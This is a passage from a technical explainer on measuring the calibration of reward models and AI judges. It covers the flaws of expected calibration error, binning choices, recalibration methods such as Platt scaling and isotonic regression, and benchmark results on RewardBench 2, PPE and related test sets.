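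ECE is not truthful, because a model can sometimes lower its ECE by misreporting probabilities it knows. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider outcomes whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If a model reports each probability exactly, almost no two of its scores are the same. Without bins, each answer then forms its own group, in which the share correct is either 0 or 1. The gap between the score and the share correct is at least 1/3 for every answer, so the ECE is also at least 1/3. A model that reports 0.5 every time has an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 answers, although its scores are useless for telling the answers apart.

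Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A model that reports honest probabilities spreads its n answers over m bins, so each bin holds fewer answers and the random error is larger. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) gives the order of magnitude of this error as √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for a model that reports the same probability for every answer and so uses only one bin. With ten bins, the honest model's random error is about three times as large.

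Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing all scores with their average never increases the ECE, whatever the outcomes. In the quiz example, giving every answer a score of 0.76 leaves the ECE at 0.22 and lowers the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.5. A developer who picks the reward model with the lowest ECE may therefore pick the least informative one.

Averaged two-bin calibration error is a proposed replacement for measures that reward misreporting. For each possible cut point between 0 and 1, it sums score minus outcome separately on each side of the cut, squares the two sums, adds the squares and divides by N², where N is the number of scored answers. The error is the average of these values over all cut points, which is 0.043 for the quiz example. The true probabilities minimize the expected error, which removes the incentive to misreport. However, giving every answer the base rate as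 its score still produces a low error, so a developer also needs a measure of discrimination.

The guarantee applies when a developer evaluates a fixed batch of answers. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that if a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction, no sound and complete calibration measure can be exactly truthful. The forecaster can then misreport later predictions to cancel earlier errors, and in one example this brings the ECE to zero.

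### Bins and small samples

The expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.6 to 50 answers, of which 40 are correct, and 0.8 to another 50, of which 30 are correct. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the mean score and the share correct are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. With bins of width 0.1, the ECE is 0.20, and the reliability diagram shows that the answers scored 0.8 are correct less often than those scored 0.6.

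There is no agreed number of bins for computing expected calibration error (ECE). *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. LM-Polygraph, an open toolkit for measuring language models' uncertainty, uses 20 by default (*Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*). Michael and colleagues used ten bins, plus an eleventh for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they are recomputed with the same bins.

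Bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of answers. With equal widths, some bins may be almost empty while others are crowded. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates for all the binned measures they tested. But where scores are sparse, such a bin can cover a wide range of scores.

Small samples bias ECE, usually upwards when the model is well calibrated. Even if 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 were exactly the right probabilities in the quiz example, the shares in a sample of 100 would differ from them by chance. ECE uses absolute deviations, which can't cancel between bins, so the expected ECE would be about 0.05. Roelofs and colleagues ran a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 images, and found that ECE systematically indicated substantial miscalibration. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated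 models, so an ECE of 0.05 on a small quiz is weak evidence of miscalibration. The ECE of 0.22 in the example is too large for this bias to explain.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two ways to correct bias in estimates of calibration error. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other, ECE-sweep, puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and increases the number of bins as long as the share of correct answers still rises from one bin to the next. In their simulations, subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones.

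ECE can also jump when scores barely change. If a model scores 100 answers at 0.5 and half are correct, its ECE is zero. If the correct answers then move to 0.501 and the wrong ones to 0.499, the ECE without bins rises to 0.499, because every answer scored 0.501 is correct and every answer scored 0.499 is wrong. ECE with bins also jumps if a bin boundary lies at 0.5.

Smooth ECE, the alternative that Błasiok and Nakkiran propose, avoids these jumps by replacing bins with weighted averages:

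1. Compute outcome minus score for each answer.
2. At each point on the scale from 0 to 1, average these differences over all answers, giving more weight to answers with nearby scores.
3. Average the absolute values of the results, giving more weight to parts of the scale with more answers.

The method sets the width of the neighbourhood automatically, so the developer has nothing to tune. If smooth ECE is 0.1, a developer could make the scores perfectly calibrated by changing them by no more than 0.1 on average. In one illustration, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smooth ECE was 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. Błasiok and Nakkiran provide a Python package, relplot, that computes the measure and draws the matching diagram.

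*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives another continuous version, which smooths the model's raw outputs before measuring the error. For the diagram, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, replace fixed bins with a rising step function fitted to the outcomes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that each flat stretch of this function can be read as a bin whose edges come from the data. In the quiz example, the scores 0.7 and 0.9 would share one flat stretch at 0.6.

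None of these alternatives measures discrimination. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are. The paper's comparison of two correction methods was much harder to read on smooth ECE plots, which omit sharpness. Reporting a proper score and AUROC next to the calibration error serves the same purpose.

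### Shapes of miscalibration

Uniform overconfidence appears as a line of points below the diagonal and roughly parallel to it. For example, answers scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 might be right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The scores are still informative, and subtracting 0.2 from each would correct them. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence. Roitman also describes S-shaped curves, which cross the diagonal because the scores are too extreme or not extreme enough.

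Scores bunched near the top leave most of a reliability diagram empty. If every answer scores between 0.91 and 0.99, all of them fall in the last of ten equal-width bins. The diagram then has a single point, which shows the average overconfidence but not whether answers scored 0.99 are correct more often than answers scored 0.91. This happens easily with reward models, because the sigmoid σ turns any raw score above about 2.2 into more than 0.9. Bins with equal numbers of answers, or a plot against the raw score, would show whether accuracy rises with the score within this narrow range.

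Confidences that chatbots state about their own answers can also bunch. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.367, compared with 0.1875 for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and scored 0.103. Flash-Lite's score was high mainly because many of its confident answers were wrong, since bunching alone doesn't make a Brier score bad.

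A calibration curve is flat when the share of correct answers is the same at every score. If answers scored 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 are all right 54% of the time, the AUROC is 0.5 and the score carries no information about correctness. A correction can then only replace every score with 0.54. In the quiz example, the upper part of the curve is flat because answers scored 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely to be right. A low score is still a useful warning, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 doesn't help a student.

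**Subgroup errors that cancel** don't show on the diagram, as in the earlier example of a verifier that gave history and chemistry answers the same score. Suppose that of the 85 quiz answers whose scores the developer replaced with 0.6, 45 are about history, with 36 right (80%), and 40 are about chemistry, with 15 right (38%). A student who uses the chatbot only for chemistry would get badly overconfident scores.

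Michael and colleagues asked chatbots to guess a person's age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. GPT-4o's average confidence was 59.8% and its average accuracy was 54.5%, a fairly small gap. But its overconfidence grew by about 6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in difficulty, so its calibration errors on the easiest and hardest questions were larger than the average gap suggests.

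Separate diagrams for each subject and difficulty level would reveal such errors. Lane describes a variant called a grouping diagram, which splits the answers in each bin into two groups chosen to differ as much as possible in accuracy. It can find subgroups the developer hadn't thought of, but it requires data on the features of each question and answer.

### Recalibration

Recalibration is the fitted conversion described earlier. It leaves the reward model itself unchanged and has four steps:

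1. Collect answers to questions that played no part in training the reward model, and label each answer as right or wrong.
2. Divide the questions into a fitting set and a test set. All answers to the same question go into the same set.
3. Fit the function on the fitting set.
4. Apply it to the test set and compute the metrics there.

The correction function needs to be fitted on new questions because a model usually does better on its training data than on other data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, a function fitted on the model's training data gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1. A separate test set is also necessary because the correction usually does better on the answers used to fit it. In the quiz example, replacing the scores with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 brought the ECE to zero because those numbers came from the same 100 answers. The 0.2 came from only 15 answers, and a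 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct answers runs from 4% to 48%. The ECE on new questions would almost certainly not be zero.

**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

probability = σ(a × r + b),

where r is the raw reward score. The parameter a stretches or compresses the scale and b shifts it. A standard optimiser finds the values that minimise log loss on the fitting set. In the quiz example, undoing σ turns the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 back into raw scores of 2.20, 0.85 and −0.85. The best fit is a = 0.46 and b = −0.49, which gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.48 and 0.29.

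The Brier score falls from 0.286 to 0.234 and the ECE from 0.22 to 0.06. The fit isn't perfect because the true pattern is flat between the upper two scores, and a logistic curve can't be flat there and fall steeply below them. But the curve has only two parameters, so it is unlikely to fit random variation in a small sample.

Guo and colleagues found that an even simpler version, temperature scaling, was often the best method for image and document classifiers. For a single score, temperature scaling keeps a and sets b to zero, so a raw score of zero always gives a probability of 0.5. This works less well for estimating whether a single answer is correct, because preference training leaves the level of the scores arbitrary and b is needed to set it.

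**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It fits a rising step function by minimising squared error, usually with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the answers by score and start with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own step.
2. Wherever a step is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat until no step is higher than the one after it.

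For five answers with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 from lowest to highest score, isotonic regression merges the second and third, giving probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The last two show the danger of a small sample, since any new answer with an equally high score would get a probability of 1. The scikit-learn guide suggests that isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 answers.

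In the quiz example, the shares never fall as the score rises (0.2, 0.6, 0.6), so isotonic regression returns them unchanged. If 16 of the 25 answers scored 0.7 had been right instead of 15, their share would be 0.64, higher than the 0.60 for answers scored 0.9. The algorithm would then merge the two groups and assign all 85 answers a value of 52/85, or about 0.61.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can repair a bad ranking. When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.603. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except that it creates ties. In the variant with 16 correct answers, merging turns some wrongly ordered pairs into ties, each of which counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the AUROC rises from 0.594 to 0.606. That gain is measured on the fitting set, and on new answers the ties could just as easily lower the AUROC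 slightly.

A developer can improve discrimination by adding information, for instance by fitting separate functions for history and chemistry. In the example with 85 merged answers, probabilities of 0.8 for history and 0.375 for chemistry would raise the overall AUROC from 0.60 to 0.76 and lower the Brier score from 0.228 to 0.190. Each function is fitted to fewer answers, however, so the same gain may not appear on new questions.

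The choice of metric also affects which recalibration method looks best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest standard ECE was also the best by their more careful estimate for only three classifiers, compared with seven for ECE-sweep. Comparing Brier scores or log losses on the test set requires no bins.

### Min-max rescaling

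Some software forces raw scores into the range from 0 to 1 by min-max rescaling:

rescaled score = (r − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

LM-Polygraph's function for computing ECE offers this as an option, off by default. An official scikit-learn example uses the same method for a classifier that doesn't output probabilities, but calls it naive and compares it with Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

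The result isn't a probability because the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are correct. The highest-scoring answer in a batch always gets 1 and the lowest always gets 0. The three answers about Schrödinger's cat, with raw scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, would get 0.05, 0 and 1, even though the third answer is wrong. If the batch also contained an answer with a raw score of −5, the same three would get 0.98, 0.98 and 1.

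Min-max rescaling turns the quiz scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 into 1, 0.67 and 0. The ECE rises from 0.22 to 0.29 and the Brier score from 0.286 to 0.331. The log loss becomes infinite because 24 wrong answers now have a score of exactly 1. The AUROC stays at 0.603, so a developer who checks only the ranking wouldn't notice that calibration had worsened.

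## Tests on pairs and small sets of answers

The most common way to test a reward model's calibration is to have it score two or four answers to the same question, one of which a benchmark marks as better. *RewardBench*, for example, pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the rejected one may contain a software bug or a wrong fact. The tester converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the higher-scoring answer is better, then compares that probability with how often the higher-scoring answer is the one marked as better.

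The design suits Bradley–Terry models because, as Roitman notes, only the differences between their scores are meaningful. It also needs no labels beyond those already in the benchmark.

### From score gaps to a calibration error

Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs of answers (the figures are invented). In 60 pairs the scores differ by 2.2, which σ converts to a probability of 0.90 that the higher-scoring answer is better. It is better in 45 of them, or 75%. In the other 40 pairs the scores differ by 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.60, and the higher-scoring answer is better in 24, or 60%. The accuracy is 69% and the ECE is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.09.

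This calculation can go wrong if the tester always lists the preferred answer first and computes the probability that the first answer wins. The outcome is then 1 for every pair, so any probability below 1 counts as an error, and the ECE in the example rises to 0.37. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped and the label reversed. That brings the ECE back to 0.09.

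A probability near 0.5 can mean that the two answers are about equally good or that the reward model saw too few similar pairs in training. To separate these cases, *RewardUQ* uses models that give each score a margin of error, for instance from the spread of scores across several small networks trained on the same pairs. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, each with a margin of 0.3, the gap lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and the probability between 0.60 and 0.83. The framework's calibration error for these bounds counts only cases where the observed share falls outside them, so very wide bounds get a perfect result. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the two score ranges don't overlap but the higher-scoring answer is the wrong one. Across the methods compared, the size and prior training of the underlying language model mattered most.

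### Score gaps with a fitted curve

*WildReward* trained a reward model without preference pairs, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A language model classified each user's next message on a scale from explicit rejection of the chatbot's answer to explicit satisfaction. Removing neutral messages left 186,000 answers with grades from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the answer's score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

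They tested calibration on the Normal level of RM-Bench by fitting a Platt curve to the score gaps in half of the data and measuring the ECE on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. About half of the pairs had a gap of at least 0.2. Accuracy on those pairs was 87%, compared with 77% or 78% on all pairs, depending on the size of the model. Accuracy on the remaining pairs must then have been a little under 70%, so the model's choices were more reliable when the gap was larger.

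The developers fitted the curve on pairs from the same benchmark, so the low ECE is evidence that a curve can convert these gaps into probabilities for similar pairs, but not that the raw gaps were calibrated or that the curve would work elsewhere. On RM-Bench's Hard level, where the wrong answer has the more appealing style, the larger model's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 69.7%. If the gaps are about as large on this level as on the Normal level, the fitted probabilities would be about nine percentage points too high on average.

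The Normal level also mixes subjects. The smaller model's accuracy was 79.3% on chat, 75.6% on mathematics and 65.8% on code, and the developers fitted one curve to all of them. Probabilities that are too high for code and too low for chat could partly cancel in a single ECE.

The training grades also reflect how users reacted, which can be misleading. Some users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, so the developers used a language model to find and correct about 572 labels based on such complaints. Without these corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing is right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A few hundred misleading reactions among 186,000 were enough to reverse its ranking of most of these pairs. Factual errors could cause a similar problem, since a student who doesn't notice an error has no reason to object to it.

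### Scores grouped into quality tiers

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports calibration for a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. The developers considered labels for nine ratings too noisy, so they grouped the ratings into three tiers: bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9). They compared the result with labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified on RewardBench answers. All three models in the table have 32 billion parameters.

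| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before reward training | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| After ordinal training on preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| After ordinal training with tier labels as well | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The accuracy in the table probably measures how often the model put an answer in the right tier, rather than how often it preferred the better answer in a pair. On the usual RewardBench comparison in the same paper, the models rank in the opposite order, with 91.3% for the one trained on preference pairs and 88.9% for the one trained with tier labels. The test in the table would then be closer to a test on single answers, although the tiers grade overall quality and not just factual correctness.

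The large fall in ECE may not mean that the model became more cautious. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 96% before reward training, 92% after ordinal training and 96% with tier labels. The best variant would then be about as confident as the model before reward training, and better calibrated mainly because it was right more often. It also had an advantage in this test because it had trained on labels with the same three tiers.

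The developers also had experts select 100 high-quality and 100 poor answers based on factual accuracy, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The best variant mostly scored the high-quality answers between 7 and 9 and the poor ones between 1 and 3. These are easy cases because the sets leave out answers of middling quality, which might include a clear, well-organised answer with one wrong date.

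### Choosing one answer out of four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the choice harder by giving the reward model four answers, only one of which is right in most categories. Random guessing then gets 25% instead of 50%. Thies and colleagues used this benchmark to measure the calibration of public reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that answer i is the best of the four is

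P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. Negative scores could then give negative probabilities, so this is presumably shorthand.)

Thies and colleagues put the probabilities for all four answers into ten equal-width bins and computed one ECE. Pooling the answers makes the ECE smaller than a reader might expect. Suppose a model always gives 0.97 to its first choice and 0.01 to each of the others, and its first choice is right 70% of the time. The first choices are overconfident by 0.27. Each of the others is right 10% of the time, so their probabilities are too low by 0.09, and they make up three quarters of the predictions. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.135, which is half the overconfidence in the first choice, the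 answer a chatbot would show.

Calibration correlated most strongly with accuracy on the overall benchmark score, but even that correlation was imperfect, so a developer can't rely on a leaderboard to find the best calibrated model. One reason may be that the calculation uses raw scores, with no fitted curve. Doubling the scores in the example to 6, 2, 2 and 0 leaves the order and the accuracy unchanged but raises the top probability from 0.76 to 0.96. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore have very different ECEs, and fitting a single scale factor would remove that difference.

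The association also varied by category. It was strongest for safety and for focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Factuality fell in between. Thies and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that safety and focus answers can be partly right, whereas a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong. The ECE in this comparison pools questions from different categories, so a model with a low ECE could still be overconfident on factual questions.

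### The factuality questions in RewardBench 2

The benchmark's factuality category is the closest to what students ask. It has 475 questions that people had put to chatbots, including one about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One rejected answer to that question includes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. In another, each Test team plays at least four innings, when the maximum is two. Such errors often appear deep inside long answers that are otherwise reasonable.

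Malik and colleagues built the category in four steps:

1. They collected answers from nine language models, some written normally and some written under an instruction to include subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate.
3. They combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones for each question.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. They discarded the question if its choice differed from GPT-4o's label, which removed about 30%.

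Natural wrong answers were harder for reward models to reject than answers with planted errors. A student chatbot's mistakes are all natural, but only about 44% of the questions use natural wrong answers, because Malik and colleagues could build fewer questions that way. A reward model's score on the whole category is therefore probably higher than it would be on real mistakes. Malik and colleagues also found no clear difference in difficulty between sets in which one model wrote all four answers and sets that mixed models.

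The table gives some of the scores they published. The judges are language models that select the best answer or rate each one.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | Judge | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Reward model | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 81.3% | 69.9% |
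| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 67.4% | 85.2% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The online database *Reward Modeling*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, has results for 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The two Gemini judges have the highest mathematics scores in the table but do much worse on factuality, so a high mathematics score is weak evidence that a judge can spot wrong facts.

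The labels may be unreliable, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had confirmed the right answer to every question kept in the set, yet scored only 73.3% when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, as may one of the two test formats, which gives only partial credit for tied ratings. But if the model's judgments change with the prompt, labels based on them are not a firm standard of truth. Discarding the questions on which the two labelling models disagreed probably also removed many of the hardest cases.

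Training data made a large difference to factuality accuracy. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two collections of preference pairs. Factuality accuracy was 75.4% with the Tulu collection and 62.5% with the Skywork collection, although Skywork's data gave much better results on focus (92.3% against 76.2%). This fits the idea that a reward model learns whatever its annotators paid attention to. But GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the Tulu collection and also labelled the factuality questions, so some of Tulu's advantage may come from agreement with GPT-4o rather than better detection of errors.

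### Questions without a right answer

All of these comparisons are constructed so that at least one answer is better than the others. If the four answers with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 all contained factual errors, the first would still get a probability of 0.76. A student usually sees only one answer, and the formula gives a single answer a probability of 1 whatever its score.

One category of RewardBench 2 has 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several right answers instead of one, along with several wrong ones. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. This tests whether the size of a gap reflects correctness, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. However, each question still includes right answers, and the test compares scores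 only within a question. Thies and colleagues left this category out of their calibration measurements because it doesn't fit the format of choosing one answer from four.

WildReward compared scores across questions. It used 948 single answers from conversations held out of training to measure how well each reward model's scores separated answers that users received well from those they received badly. The WildReward model had a clearly higher AUROC than the Bradley–Terry models, as expected if training on individual grades helps to set the absolute level of a score. But AUROC measures only discrimination, not calibration, and the labels record whether a user seemed satisfied, which can happen even when the answer is wrong.

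## Tests on single answers with known correctness

A student usually sees only one answer, so the most direct test of a reward score is to give the reward model single answers of known correctness and check how often answers with a given score are right. Few researchers have done this with a preference-trained model, so most of the evidence comes from one data set and one paper.

### The labelled answers

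Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one part on human preference and another on correctness. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, or 81,760 answers in total. The prompts come from five older benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- GPQA has graduate-level science questions.
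- MATH has mathematics problems.
- MBPP+ asks for short programs.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

Frick and colleagues took up to 500 random prompts from each benchmark and gave each one 32 times to Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each set of 32 answers comes from a single chatbot, so the wrong ones are mistakes it actually made. The benchmark's own checker labelled each answer right or wrong, for instance by running the code or comparing the final answer with the key.

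They then dropped every prompt on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, and most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right. This makes sense for testing how well a reward model chooses between answers, because it can't choose a better one when all are equally good. For calibration, it means the set lacks most of the questions that a student's chatbot would nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong.

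The labels cover only the final answer, so a chatbot that guesses the right letter in a multiple-choice question is marked right even if its explanation is nonsense. Frick and colleagues removed prompts with very few right answers partly for this reason, but this doesn't help much on GPQA, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online summary of the work, lists the AUROC of five reward models from 2024 in a table.

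| Reward model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.760 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.704 | 0.570 | 0.660 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.678 | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.665 | 0.558 | 0.718 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.663 | 0.560 | 0.678 |

On general knowledge, the scores separate right from wrong answers moderately well. On graduate-level science, even the best model is not far above chance.

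These figures measure how well the scores rank answers to the same question. Frick and colleagues min-max rescaled the 32 scores for each prompt before computing AUROC. This removes the arbitrary constant that preference training leaves in each question's scores, but it also removes any sign that one question is harder than another. A chatbot that writes a single answer can't rescale its score this way, because it has no other answers' scores to rescale it against.

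Developers still use the set. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists it among its benchmarks, along with RewardBench 2. But developers usually report ranking accuracy, which does not measure calibration.

### One reward model's scores on single answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on PPE by scoring 5,120 single answers, 1,024 from each of five benchmarks, with the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. After a sigmoid was applied, the raw scores averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455, nearly all of it due to overconfidence, since the average score exceeded the accuracy by 0.43.

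The size of this gap depends on the mix of questions. If a chatbot answered 90% of its students' questions correctly and its answers' scores averaged 0.90, there would be no overall gap, even if the scores were no more useful for identifying wrong answers. So a developer can't use the 0.43 gap as a standard correction.

Agnihotri and Kapoor randomly split the questions into two halves, fitted a Platt curve to 100 labelled answers from one half, and measured ECE on the other. Those 100 labels were enough to remove most of the miscalibration, with ECE falling from 0.455 to 0.073 on average over 20 repetitions.

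The corrected probabilities were still not very informative. Their Brier score was only about an eighth lower than the score from predicting the base rate for every answer. Verdicts based on them were correct for 66.8% of the answers, compared with 53% if every answer had been called wrong.

A simple calibrated score with about the same Brier score would sort the answers into two equal groups, with 29% of the answers correct in one and 65% in the other. A student would learn something from knowing an answer's group, but about a third of the answers in the better group would still be wrong.

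Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,600 improved the Brier score only from 0.217 to 0.210. Fitting two parameters doesn't take many labels, so the main limit is probably the information in the reward model's score.

### The same model on pairs

The same reward model looks far better on tests where it chooses between answers. The table shows its results after fitting on 100 labels per test set.

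| Test set | Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | Is this answer right? | 66.8% | 0.073 |
| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is right? | 74.4% | 0.063 |
| RewardBench 2 | Which of several answers is best? | 89.4% | 0.030 |
| RM-Bench | Which of two answers is better? | 95.1% | 0.022 |

A developer who looked only at RM-Bench would conclude that the model is both accurate and well calibrated. (The paper's Brier scores for the last three sets appear to add up the errors on all the options, so they can't be compared with the 0.217 on PPE.)

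Part of the difference comes from the task. Comparing answers to the same question cancels the question's arbitrary constant, and one of the answers is always better. The format also matches the model's training, to which Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute its good results on preference pairs.

The errors themselves probably matter at least as much. In PPE, the right and wrong answers to a prompt come from the same chatbot and can be very similar. Frick and colleagues also paired right answers from PPE with wrong answers to the same prompt, and an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the right answer in only 61% of pairs on average. The question's constant can't explain this result, because it cancels when two answers to the same question are compared. Malik and colleagues likewise found that reward models had more trouble rejecting natural errors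 than planted ones.

According to *Diffusion Reward Models*, JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled by objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. As in RM-Bench, the task is to choose one of two answers, but the newer Skywork model's accuracy is about 20 percentage points lower on JudgeBench.

### Comparison with two judges

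Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the reward model with two judges and fitted all three on the same labelled answers. Both judges start from the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The first is a token-probability judge, which reads a question and an answer and assigns probabilities to the letters for "correct" and "incorrect". The second, which they call a decision model, replaces the usual output layer with one trained to spread probability over a list of named options.

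The researchers' company, FuturixAI, built the decision model, so independent replication would be especially useful. The table gives the results on PPE after fitting on 100 labels, with the base-rate prediction for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every answer | 53% | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.691 | about 0 |
| Token-probability judge | 65.8% | 0.709 | 0.222 | 0.642 | 0.059 |
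| Skywork reward model | 66.8% | 0.708 | 0.217 | 0.636 | 0.073 |
| Decision model | 73.5% | 0.809 | 0.184 | 0.562 | 0.058 |

The reward model and the token-probability judge are almost equally good, although the reward model has 8 billion parameters and the judge about 27 billion. Preference training on 26 million pairs therefore seems to have given the smaller model roughly as much information about correctness as a much larger model has without special training. The decision model is much better than both. It had a lower Brier score with no labels than either of the others had with 1,600 labels.

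The token-probability judge and the decision model have very different AUROCs but nearly the same ECE (0.059 and 0.058), so ECE alone would not have shown the difference.

The order in which a prompt lists "correct" and "incorrect" can also change a judge's verdict. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked every question in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Without this step, the token-probability judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on PPE, and the decision model lost at most 0.8.

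The researchers trained new output layers on 1,600 labelled answers to test whether the output layer alone explains the decision model's lead. A new output layer lowered the ordinary language model's Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198. This layer is in effect a small verifier, and it did better than the reward model, which scored 0.210 with the same labels. The decision model scored 0.177 with a newly trained layer, so most of its lead came from its internal representation of the answer.

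On both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, the reward model had a lower Brier score than the decision model in all 20 splits, and its accuracy was 6 and 4 percentage points higher, respectively. On single answers, it was also better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in two of the five domains, code and GPQA, so a developer can't assume that the best judge on average will also be the best on a particular subject.

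### Results by subject

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are the closest of the five domains to the factual questions students ask, although both are multiple choice and many of their questions also require reasoning. The decision model had the best AUROC on MMLU-Pro, and the reward model beat it on GPQA. The paper gives calibration by domain only for the two judges, so we can't tell whether the reward model's probabilities are better calibrated on facts than on code.

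The next table shows the decision model's results by domain. The second ECE column shows the error after a Platt fit on mathematics answers only. The last column counts the answers that the model scored above 0.9 before any fit.

| Domain | Share right | ECE before fitting | ECE after mathematics fit | Share right when score is above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 94% of 224 |
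| GPQA | 0.39 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 76% of 49 |
| MATH | 0.36 | 0.084 | 0.048 | 87% of 128 |
| IFEval | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 91% of 197 |
| MBPP+ | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 74% of 487 |

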